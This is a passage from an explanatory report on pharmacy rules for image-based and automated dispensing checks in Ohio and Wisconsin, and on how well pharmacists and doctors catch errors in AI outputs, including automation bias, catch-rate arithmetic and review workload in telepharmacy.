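- the product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, unless the pharmacy's system already holds them

If the prescription includes several units, such as three inhalers, the pharmacist must be able to see each one and its label. The system must also supply stock images of the correct drug.

If the required 300 pixels per inch refers to an inch of the actual tray, a tablet 8 mm across spans about 94 pixels and a character 1.5 mm high spans about 18. That should be enough to read a crisp imprint, but perhaps not a shallow one in poor light. The rule also requires the images to be clear and unobstructed, so a pharmacy can't rely on the pixel count alone.

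Photographing returned stock closes a gap in the barcode check. When a patient never collects a medicine, the pharmacy may put the container back on the shelf and use it for somebody else. Any mistake the original technician made in filling it will still be there. A photograph of the container and its label shows the pharmacist that the tablets didn't come straight from the manufacturer's bottle.

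If a technician or intern overrides an error, warning or alert about the system's accuracy or operation, a pharmacist must review and authorise the override before the medicine goes out. For example, if the software warns that the folic acid looks like methotrexate and the technician overrides the warning because they blame the lighting, the pharmacist has to review that decision. The system records the pharmacist's authorisation through "positive identification", Ohio's term for a secure record of who did something. The pharmacist's check of the product needs the same kind of record.

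This safeguard works only if a warning appears. If a classifier passes the wrong tablet with high confidence, the pharmacist has no warning to override, and the remaining protection is their own check of the photograph.

The rule also lets pharmacists refuse to use electronic verification if, in their professional judgement, the system, the staff or the pharmacy's processes endanger patients. A pharmacist could refuse, for instance, because the photographs were blurred or untrained staff were taking them. The rule doesn't explicitly protect a pharmacist whose employer objects, so this right may be harder to use than it looks.

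The pharmacist must hold an Ohio licence, work for the pharmacy that runs the system, and be physically practising in an Ohio pharmacy under the same ownership. A chain can therefore have a pharmacist in Cleveland check bottles in Toledo, but not from home. By contrast, Ohio's proposed rules on remote processing would cover DUR done from a pharmacist's residence.

After the check, staff may put on the lid or seal and prepare the package for delivery, but may not otherwise handle the drug. This prevents someone from moving tablets to another bottle after the pharmacist has approved the image. For medicines the pharmacy mixes itself, a pharmacist can check the ingredients from images but must inspect the finished preparation in person for particles, discolouration and other defects.

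Pharmacies must keep the images for one year and the records of authorised overrides for three years. If a patient complains after 18 months, the pharmacy may be able to show who authorised an override but not what the tablets looked like. That would make it harder for a board to determine whether the pharmacist could have seen the mistake.

The vendor or manufacturer must validate the system before its first use, overseen by an Ohio-licensed pharmacist. Validation means documented proof that the system consistently does what its specifications and the rule require. The pharmacy must repeat the validation at least once a year and whenever it adds a process or makes a material change, and must keep the proof for three years. Staff need a documented test of competence, and another after any major update. If the system malfunctions, the pharmacy must stop using it, find the cause and revalidate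 it before using it again.

The rule sets no minimum accuracy for the system. That makes some sense where a pharmacist looks at every picture, but it means that much of what validation proves depends on the vendor's specifications.

### Ohio's proposals for machines that dispense

Ohio proposed replacing this rule five days before it took effect. One of the eight draft rules in the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Shared Services, Remote Pharmacy Functions, and Automated Distribution Systems* (2026) would move the image rule to a new number, 4729:5-3-25.3, with no significant changes.

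The drafts on automated pharmacy systems, which are machines that store, package or dispense drugs, are more relevant here. Some of these machines do so without a pharmacist checking the finished product. A pharmacist would still have to authorise each patient's prescription before the machine dispensed it.

For the machine's first 45 days, a pharmacist would also have to check everything it dispensed. The machine would pass if it was at least 99.985% accurate, which allows about one error in 6,667. After that, the pharmacy would check a sample of at least 5% of prescriptions if the machine dispensed fewer than 10,000 dosage units a day, and at least 2% if it dispensed more. If the machine selected the wrong drug, pharmacists would immediately have to go back to checking everything until the pharmacy showed that it had found and dealt with the cause.

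The strictness of the 45-day test depends on how busy the machine is. If the board counts accuracy by prescription, a machine that fills 100 a day will fill 4,500 during the test. A single error would lower its accuracy to 99.978%, below the standard, so the machine could pass only by making no errors. Even then, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 1,500, by the 3/n rule used earlier for rare fatal errors. The pharmacy would need about 20,000 prescriptions without an error to show with 95% confidence that the machine met the standard.

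Sampling is better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. Suppose a technician loads the wrong drug into a canister and it goes into 40 prescriptions. A random 5% sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and a 2% sample has about a 55% chance. Some of the other patients may already have the wrong drug by the time the error is found.

Oddly, the two sampling rates also require fewer checks just above the threshold than just below it. At 30 tablets per prescription, a machine that dispenses 9,900 tablets a day fills 330 prescriptions, and the pharmacy would check about 17 of them. If the machine filled 340, the pharmacy would check only about seven.

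Most of this approach is several years old. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Hearing Summary Report* (2020) records a dispute over an earlier draft with the same 45-day test and accuracy standard. That draft required a 5% sample from every machine and let the board approve exceptions to the accuracy standard. The new draft lowers the rate to 2% for busy machines and has no provision for such exceptions.

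In 2020 the National Association of Chain Drug Stores called the 45-day and 5% requirements arbitrary, and wanted pharmacies to design their own checks. A Kroger facility that fills prescriptions for other pharmacies objected that some systems count thousands of prescriptions an hour, so checking 5% by hand would take a lot of staff time. It asked for a manual check of 14 days or less. The board replied that the rule takes the pharmacist out of the final check, so the machine should first be shown to be reliable. The board had already cut the test from 90 days to 45.

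The companies' objection to the numbers was reasonable, since the board's replies cite no data for either one. But their alternative, periodic reviews that each pharmacy designs for itself, would have made it hard for the board to compare machines or tell whether a pharmacy was checking enough.

The board also explained in 2020 that verification means the drug dispensed "matches what was entered into the system". A machine could therefore score 100% even if some of the prescriptions it dispensed had been entered incorrectly.

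Another part of the 2026 package covers machines that give medicines directly to outpatients, much like Amazon's clinic kiosks. These would hold only sealed, prepackaged drugs and no controlled substances. They would have to show a pharmacist images of the drug and its label that meet the same 300-pixel standard. Patients could ask for immediate counselling by phone or video, and the pharmacist could stop the machine from releasing a medicine until the patient had received counselling.

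Comments on the package closed on 30 September 2026, but that did not put any of it into force. In 2020 the board held a public hearing, considered the comments, and refiled the disputed rules with the Joint Committee on Agency Rule Review, a committee of state legislators. The August image rule applies until the board completes the same process for its replacement.

### Why Wisconsin lets a machine check the product

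Wisconsin goes further than Ohio's image rule by letting a machine verify some products without a pharmacist looking at a picture. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Pharmacy Practice* still reserves DUR for a pharmacist.

When the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board rewrote these rules, it explained the limits on the machine's role. The machine must be inside the pharmacy, read barcodes or something similar, and have passed an accuracy validation. The drug must be in the manufacturer's final package, or in one that a pharmacist has confirmed is correctly labelled. The machine may check only medicines that an authorised person will administer within an institution such as a hospital, so it may not check a bottle of loose tablets that a patient will take home.

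These conditions deal with the barcode's main weakness. A sealed package is much less likely than an open stock bottle to contain someone else's tablets, and a nurse will usually see the medicine before the patient takes it. A similar rule in Iowa at the time let machines verify products that were already packaged, but required a pharmacist to check anything that needed more handling than adding a patient label.

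Wisconsin also lets trained technicians check products, including in community pharmacies. They must first complete 500 checks over at least five days with 99.8% accuracy, which allows one mistake. A technician who makes an average of one mistake in every 200 checks would still pass about 29% of the time. In a community pharmacy, the patient must also have a way to check the medicine, such as a description of the tablet on the label.

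A draft rule revision by the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board (2026) would have the record identify the "individual", instead of the pharmacist, responsible for each part of the final check. It would not change the pharmacist's duty to do DUR or the section on automated checks. The draft was still on the board's agenda in August 2026, according to the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services.

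Neither version makes clear whose name to record when a machine does the check. Both mention automated technology but require the name of the technician "performing the check". The existing wording at least puts the responsible pharmacist on record, whereas "individual" in the other version could mean somebody else.

The main reason to separate the product check from DUR is that a pharmacy can test how well the product check works. It can scan thousands of packages, count the mismatches the scanner misses and decide whether that is good enough. DUR has no equivalent set of right answers to test against, since two good pharmacists may reasonably disagree about whether a frail patient should have a particular drug. The product check also can't make up for a poor DUR. The woman on warfarin may still bleed if she gets the antibiotic her doctor ordered, even though the barcode, tablets and label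 all match.

Separating the two also saves pharmacists' time. Wisconsin tested automated checks in a pilot that could run from October 2016 to September 2019. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services said the aim was to make pharmacists more available for other patient care and that the pilot was "not intended to reduce pharmacist staffing levels". A pharmacy could still use the technology to cut staff, unless another rule prevents it.

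## How often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

All of these checks depend on how many errors the reviewer notices and corrects. That share is the catch rate, and it helps determine how many errors reach patients:

errors released = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a pharmacy's AI drafts 10,000 messages and 2% of them are wrong. If pharmacists catch 60% of those 200 wrong messages, they release the other 80. If they catch only 40%, they release 120.

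The formula treats the error rate and the catch rate as separate, but the first may affect the second. Suppose a better model halves the error rate to 1%, and pharmacists, now seeing fewer mistakes, become less careful and catch only 20% of them. Patients would receive 80 errors, the same number as before.

The catch rate also counts every error equally. If 180 of 200 errors are minor and 20 are serious, pharmacists could catch 117 minor ones and three serious ones. Their catch rate would be 60%, but they would miss 17 of the 20 serious errors.

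A pharmacy can't work out its catch rate from near misses alone. For example, 120 near misses could be 60% of 200 errors or 40% of 300. In the first case 80 errors reached patients, and in the second 180 did.

The error rate is hard to measure too. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to count errors in notes written by three AI scribes. Given the same strict instructions, one model flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and another 54.8%. A pharmacy buying a drafting tool should therefore ask how the vendor counted errors as well as how many it found.

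Researchers can measure a catch rate directly by planting known errors and seeing how many the reviewers correct.

### Doctors who answered patients from AI drafts

Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

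- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. If the pharmacy in the example above caught one-third of its 200 errors, it would release about 133.

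*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 doctors failed to address each error. Only seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked the facts.

Only five of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis error, which could have killed the child. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

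*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises the doctors as catching about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. These results don't really support the earlier suggestion that omitted warnings are probably the hardest errors to notice, but with only four faulty drafts, the study could easily have missed a difference.

The overall figure is also rough. Twenty doctors and four errors make 80 judgements, and even if these were all independent, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Because all of the doctors worked from AI drafts, the study can't show how many would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. It does show that doctors can approve drafts that contain errors.

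### Pharmacists who checked pictures of pills

The best evidence on pharmacists comes from the University of Michigan. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images of the prescribed drug. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice.

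Half of the pharmacists saw tick boxes that showed whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, according to the AI. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence. The software produced the chart by making 50 predictions for each picture, with different parts of its neural network switched off at random. The chart showed a green peak if the predictions agreed and a flat spread of several colours if they varied.

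In the AI block, 24 of the 100 bottles contained the wrong drug. The AI rejected 22 of these but approved two. It also rejected 16 of the 76 correctly filled bottles. The software is normally about 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose extra pictures that it got wrong to see how pharmacists reacted.

The table shows the share of decisions the pharmacists got right. The first column covers decisions they made without AI advice, so its figure is the same whatever the AI would have recommended.

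| Bottle and advice | No AI | Tick boxes | Tick boxes and confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Correct advice from the AI helped pharmacists a lot when the bottle held the wrong drug. Without the AI, they would have let through about 19 of every 100 wrong bottles. With the tick boxes and an AI that flagged the same share of wrong bottles as in the experiment, they would have let through about nine.

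Wrong AI advice most clearly worsened pharmacists' decisions when the bottle held the right drug. With the tick boxes, pharmacists rejected 18.8% of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had rejected, compared with 5.4% of correct bottles when they worked alone. Rejecting a correct bottle wastes time but doesn't give a patient the wrong drug.

The more dangerous case is when the AI approves a wrong drug. Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists in this case, but the evidence is weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 judgements. The 83.3% and 76.7% in the table are 25 and 23 correct judgements, a difference of two.

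Pharmacists who had the chart as well as the tick boxes caught more of the wrong drugs than those with only the tick boxes, and catching wrong drugs matters more to patients than overall accuracy. The group with only the tick boxes got 94.2% of all decisions right, compared with 93.1% for the group with both and 91.3% for pharmacists without AI. The tick-box group scored highest because most bottles were correct and these pharmacists accepted nearly all of the ones the AI approved.

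The chart also seemed to speed up decisions. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, pharmacists with the chart took 4.82 seconds on average and those with only the tick boxes took 5.08. When it wrongly rejected one, the averages were 7.61 and 9.28 seconds. The tick boxes alone saved no time compared with working unaided.

The chart may not fully explain this, because the pharmacists who had it were on average about seven years younger. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study of the same 30 people, reports that displaying uncertainty made pharmacists look at the original pictures for longer. That may be good for safety, but it makes the time saving less certain.

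The chart had mixed effects on trust. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) asked the same pharmacists to rate their trust in the AI after every bottle (*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*). Pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more by the end. In both groups, an AI mistake reduced trust by more than a correct answer raised it.

Pharmacists with the chart also lost some trust when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug. Sixteen of the 22 charts for those bottles showed mixed colours, and the pharmacists probably took the AI's uncertainty as a sign that it was unreliable. Ideally, they would have welcomed a correct and suitably cautious warning.

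### What carries over from doctors to pharmacists

The two groups had very different catch rates, but their tasks were also very different. The pharmacists could see both pictures and had to decide whether they matched. To catch the ketoacidosis error, a doctor had to recognise an emergency that the draft didn't mention.

Reviewing a drafted message is much closer to the doctors' task, because pharmacists also have to notice the one wrong statement in text that is mostly right. There is also evidence that wrong advice can mislead pharmacists on clinical questions. In the Singapore study described earlier, they became less accurate on dosing errors with an LLM's help.

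The doctors' catch rate of one-third is not a good estimate for pharmacists. Pharmacists check other people's work all day, whereas doctors more often write their own replies, so a pharmacist might well do better on the misspelt medicine name. But the blood clot and the ketoacidosis called for a diagnosis, which is more a doctor's job, so a pharmacist might do the same or worse on those.

Studies of AI drafts in working clinics don't settle how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers one pilot with eight clinical pharmacists among its 162 users, but the pilot didn't measure how many errors they caught.

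A pharmacy can't use the pill experiment to predict its own catch rate either. The pharmacists in the experiment worked in a quiet place, knew that researchers were recording their decisions, and learned after each bottle whether they had been right, whereas a pharmacist at work may never hear about a mistake. Wrong drugs were also far more common in the experiment than they should be in any pharmacy.

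### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A reviewer makes a commission error by following wrong advice, such as approving "once daily" for weekly methotrexate because the AI suggested it. An omission error is a failure to act because the software gave no warning. For example, a pharmacist might approve an antibiotic for a patient on warfarin because no interaction alert appeared.

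Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

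The Michigan pharmacists resisted wrong advice much better. One likely reason is that they could check it against two pictures in a few seconds, while a mammogram rating takes more judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is a good reason to put the prescriber's original words next to the AI's directions. If the pharmacist has to open another program to find them, some errors will get through because trusting the draft seemed quicker.

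Rare errors probably make reviewers less vigilant. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a pharmacist reads 49 good ones for every bad one and comes to feel that careful checking is unnecessary. Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to the doctors in their study, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Catch rates could be even lower in a pharmacy where far fewer drafts are wrong. But an error may stand out more when the system is nearly always right, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

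The AI's fluent writing may make its mistakes harder to catch, because it lacks the clumsy wording that often gives away a person's mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluency plausibly strengthens automation bias, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

Reviewers also do worse under real working pressure than in experiments, according to *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters for cancer patients. Checking for omissions is especially likely to suffer. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) notes that to find them, busy clinicians must run through a separate checklist from memory, besides answering the message.

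The design of the screen can make this worse. If a draft arrives with "approve" already selected, the pharmacist can release it with one click, but correcting it means finding the error, typing a correction and perhaps telephoning the patient. The Michigan pharmacists could choose either "accept" or "reject" with one click. A message system could make the choice more even by having no default and asking the pharmacist to confirm the drug, dose and frequency separately. Even then, a hurried pharmacist could confirm all three without checking them.

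### What might raise the catch rate

Having pharmacists decide before they see the AI's answer may reduce automation bias, but experiments have had mixed results. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first judgement. In another study it cites, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start. Those who saw it later rarely changed their minds, which suggests that people can become as attached to their own first answer as to the AI's.

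Kim and colleagues tested both arrangements with 50 pharmacists on the pill-checking task. In one, the AI's advice was visible throughout. In the other, the advice appeared only if it differed from the pharmacist's decision, along with a prompt to confirm or change that decision. These prompts changed pharmacists' trust in the AI by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with six for advice that was visible from the start.

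That is less surprising given how often the challenges were wrong. The AI disagreed with the pharmacists in about 1,030 of nearly 4,800 checks, and by the paper's counts it was wrong in about four-fifths of those, largely because the researchers had again filled the test with the software's errors. A system working at its usual accuracy would raise far fewer false challenges, and pharmacists might tolerate it better. The paper doesn't report whether either arrangement led to more correct decisions.

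For messages, writing a full reply before seeing the AI's draft would take pharmacists too long. A quicker option might be to read the patient's question and decide whether it is urgent before the draft appears. This wouldn't catch a misspelt medicine name, but it might have helped in the blood clot and ketoacidosis cases, because the drafts would have been less likely to shape the doctors' expectations.

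Highlighting differences is more promising for facts that software can compare. The tick boxes in the Michigan experiment did this for pills by marking any feature that didn't match, and the pharmacists caught more wrong drugs when the marks were right. For label directions, software could highlight "daily" in the draft and "weekly" in the prescription. But pharmacists may start to read only the highlights, and if the software misses a difference, they could assume the unhighlighted text is correct.

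An explanation from the AI is less useful than a highlighted difference. A pharmacist can check the difference against the prescription, but a persuasive explanation may just give them another reason to agree with the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Showing pharmacists the AI's confidence seems to help when that confidence is low for good reason. One Michigan pharmacist told the researchers, "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down". But it doesn't help them catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, and a green chart could even discourage a second look. The confidence scores also need to reflect how often the software is right, and an LLM's "I'm certain" in a message may not be based on any measurement.

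A pharmacy could measure its own catch rate by occasionally inserting a draft with a known mistake and recording whether the pharmacist corrects it. If the pharmacist misses the mistake, the pharmacy could block the draft from going out. These tests might also keep reviewers alert. Airport security does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

The number of test errors needed to measure a catch rate p to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, is about

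n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.1²

If reviewers catch around 60% of errors (p), the pharmacy needs about 92 test errors (n). At one test error per 200 drafts, that would take about 18,400 drafts. A large online pharmacy could get through that many quickly, but a small one might take years. The test errors would also have to resemble real mistakes, because obvious ones would make the catch rate look too high.

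Just knowing that there are errors to find may help reviewers catch them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which radiologists searched for errors that researchers had put into 200 written reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. These rates are far above the rate among Biro's doctors, though part of the gap must come from the type of error. Several of the planted mistakes, such as misspellings and confusing left with right, took less clinical reasoning to find than a missed diagnosis.

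The way a reviewer corrects a draft can also introduce errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts themselves, and for others told the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than direct editing but introduced new errors. A pharmacist who asks an AI to correct the word "daily" should reread the whole message, because the AI may have changed something else.

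### Whether review is only a formality

Review still has some value if doctors catch only one-third of the errors, although a critic could reasonably call it a formality that mainly supplies a signature. In the example of 10,000 messages, it would stop about 67 errors, some of which could be dangerous.

The pill experiment is stronger evidence against the objection. When the AI approved a wrong drug, the pharmacists still rejected it about four times in five. Those 60 judgements are too few to give a precise rate, but pharmacists who simply followed the AI's advice would have rejected none. The eye-tracking results are consistent with this, since pharmacists gave the AI's advice 19% to 26% of their glances and looked at the picture of the filled bottle as often as they did without the advice.

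Clinicians in working clinics also edit drafts or leave them unused. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received.

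These figures show that clinicians are selective, but not that they are good at finding errors. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many drafts went unused without anyone rejecting them. The eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study often edited drafts to suit local practice and their patients' expectations rather than to correct mistakes.

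*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* comes closer to measuring errors. Its LLM checker found 0.27 errors per draft in drafts that clinicians had used, against a comparison figure of 0.69. This suggests that clinicians tend not to use the worse drafts, but the difference may also arise because simple questions get better drafts and are easier to answer with a draft. The error count also depends on the LLM checker, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that such checkers are poor at noticing omissions.

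If the pharmacists at a particular pharmacy approve nearly every AI draft unchanged, either the drafts are excellent or the pharmacists aren't reading them properly. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes the same point about light editing in general. To find out which explanation is right, the pharmacy would have to plant errors in some drafts or have a second pharmacist recheck a sample of the approved ones.

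## What review costs in time when pharmacists work remotely

Reading every draft carefully takes a lot of a pharmacist's time, and telepharmacy makes that time harder to limit. At a pharmacy counter, the number of patients who come in roughly limits how much there is to check. A remote pharmacist may check work for several sites or from a queue that many pharmacies share, and software can add drafts much faster than anyone can read them.

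### When a draft saves time

AI drafting saves a pharmacist time only if

review time + expected editing time < writing time

Expected editing time is the share of drafts that need editing multiplied by the average time an edit takes. Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to write a reply to a patient, 45 seconds to review a draft, and one minute to edit each of the 40% of drafts that need it. Replying from a draft then takes an average of 45 + 0.4 × 60 = 69 seconds, 51 seconds less than writing the reply.

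Most of that saving disappears if the drafts are poor. If the pharmacist rejects half of them, writes those replies from scratch and edits another fifth, the average time per reply is 45 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 = 117 seconds, only three seconds less than writing every reply from scratch.

A comparison of reviewing a draft with writing a reply from scratch should include the time spent looking things up in both cases, because the pharmacist has to check the prescription and the patient's record either way. For a reply like "Yes, you can take it with food", those checks are nearly all of the work, so a draft can't save much time.

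The comparison also assumes that the pharmacist would have written the message anyway. If the software drafts a follow-up for every patient who starts a new medicine, and the pharmacy didn't send these before, all of the review time is extra, though the messages may still be worth sending.

Reviewing 1,200 drafts a day at 45 seconds each takes 15 pharmacist-hours, which is nearly two eight-hour shifts without breaks or phone calls. If a quarter of the drafts also need a two-minute edit, editing adds another 10 hours.

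For label directions, AI mostly saves technicians' time, because pharmacists already had to check the directions that technicians typed. It may even take pharmacists more time.

### How much time drafting has saved in practice

Most time measurements for AI drafts come from doctors' clinics. Garcia and colleagues at Stanford tested drafted replies with 162 clinicians, including the eight clinical pharmacists mentioned earlier, for five weeks in summer 2023. According to *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable*, the clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and the time they spent reading, writing and acting on replies did not change. They found the tool easy to use and good for their well-being, so drafts may make the work feel easier even when they don't save time.

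The low rate of use could explain why the drafts saved no time. Suppose a clinician reads every draft, uses one in five without edits, and writes the other four replies from scratch. The drafts save time only if reading one takes less than a fifth of the time needed to write a reply, or under 24 seconds for a two-minute reply.

The New York study mentioned earlier, in which clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts, did find a time saving. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024 and reports that response times fell by 7%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds when clinicians used AI, which implies that a response normally took nearly five minutes.

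If the 20-second saving applies only to replies that started from a draft, time spent reading unused drafts could cancel it out. Clinicians left about four drafts unused for every one they used, so spending more than five seconds on each unused draft would erase the saving. The researchers warn that reviewing and editing drafts might also offset it.

Those trials used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may write drafts that need less editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a large rural health system. The researchers built a tool to compare AI drafts with real replies and used it to evaluate several models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

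The best models reduced clinicians' expected editing by 25% to 26%, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Patient Care Online (2026) notes that the researchers have yet to measure actual editing time. The time saved could differ from 25%, because a clinician may spend a minute deciding whether a word is right and only a second changing it.

Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the Dartmouth team, said in *Writing patient messages with AI* (Today's Hospitalist) that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. In the earlier example, a reply takes two minutes to write and a draft takes 45 seconds to review. If editing time rises in proportion to the amount of text changed, reviewing the draft and editing 75% of it takes 135 seconds, which is 15 seconds longer than writing the reply from scratch. The two take equally long when the pharmacist changes 62.5%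 of the text.

None of these studies timed pharmacists checking AI drafts against prescriptions. The Michigan pharmacists needed about five seconds to check each bottle, but they didn't have to judge whether the drug was right for the patient. Drug utilization review (DUR) may take a few seconds for a familiar refill or ten minutes if the pharmacist has to call the prescriber, so an average is a poor guide to how long any one prescription will take.

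### Why the queue grows so quickly

A pharmacist who is busy 95% of the time sounds only slightly busier than one who is busy 80% of the time, but the difference for patients can be large. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer,

average time in the system = average review time ÷ (1 − share of time occupied)

where time in the system includes both waiting and review. With an average review time of 45 seconds, one pharmacist could read at most 80 drafts an hour.

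| Share of time occupied | Drafts arriving per hour | Average time from arrival to release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 1.5 minutes |
| 80% | 64 | 3.75 minutes |
| 90% | 72 | 7.5 minutes |
| 95% | 76 | 15 minutes |
| 99% | about 79 | 75 minutes |

When the share of the pharmacist's time spent on review rises from 80% to 95%, the average time a draft spends waiting and being reviewed quadruples, although only 12 more drafts arrive each hour. When the pharmacist has little spare time, the queue takes much longer to clear after a busy spell or one difficult case.

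The model makes several assumptions:

- drafts arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate
- review times vary widely around their average (technically, they follow an exponential distribution)
- the pharmacist takes drafts in the order they arrive and never leaves the queue
- the rates stay the same for long enough for the queue to settle

Each of these assumptions sometimes fails in real pharmacies. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the average time at 95% would be about eight minutes instead of 15, though still 3.5 times as long as at 80%. But software that releases a night's worth of refill messages at 8 a.m. would create a much longer queue than the model predicts. Reviewing drafts in order would also be dangerous for the patient with swollen lips, because her question could wait behind 20 delivery notices. The software should move urgent messages to the front,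 but it can do so only if it identifies them as urgent.

If two pharmacists, each busy 95% of the time, take drafts from a single queue, the average time falls from 15 minutes to about 7.7 because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Sharing queues in this way is one of the main attractions of remote work for a company with hundreds of pharmacies. But the company can use the gain to give each pharmacist more work instead. Two pharmacists who share a queue could each be busy 89% of the time and still match the 3.75-minute average of one pharmacist working alone who is busy 80% of the time.

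A pharmacist who can't control how many drafts arrive may respond by reading faster. With 76 drafts an hour, cutting the average review from 45 seconds to about 39 would bring a draft's average time in the system back down from 15 minutes to 3.75. The pharmacist might save those six seconds by not opening the prescriber's original order, and would then probably catch fewer errors.

### What a remote pharmacist can't check directly

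Remote work also makes some reviews slower. If a photograph is blurred, a pharmacist in the building can walk over and open the bottle, but a remote pharmacist has to ask the technician for another picture. The pharmacist and the technician both lose time, and a pharmacist with a long queue may be tempted to accept the blurred one.

Suppose one pharmacist supervises four remote dispensing sites that each fill 100 prescriptions a day. At 45 seconds each, reviewing the 400 prescriptions takes five hours. Checking the photographs at the Michigan pharmacists' speed adds about 33 minutes. If a fifth of the prescriptions need three minutes of counselling, that adds four hours. The total is more than nine and a half hours, before any calls to prescribers. Counselling is the easiest step to cut, because staff can't release a bottle without a check but can always record that the patient declined counselling.

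*Community Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Telemedicine-Enabled Medication Dispensing in Jordan*, a 2026 survey of 350 pharmacists, found that 91.4% were concerned about being unable to assess patients and check that a medicine was appropriate without direct interaction, and 84.9% were concerned about unclear responsibility for errors. The survey did not measure how often these problems occurred.

Pharmacists can learn by telephone some of what they would learn in person. *Obtaining medication histories via telepharmacy* compared medication lists compiled by telephone with lists compiled face to face. Most patients' lists matched completely, and about three-quarters of the differences were low-risk. Differences were more likely for non-prescription medicines and those applied to the skin, so a pharmacist on the phone should ask about these specifically. The same pharmacist compiled both lists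 for every patient and might have remembered answers from the first conversation, which could have made the telephone look more accurate than it is.

But if a pharmacist made a four-minute call for one in ten of the 1,200 drafts, the calls alone would take eight hours.

### Whether busier pharmacists make more mistakes

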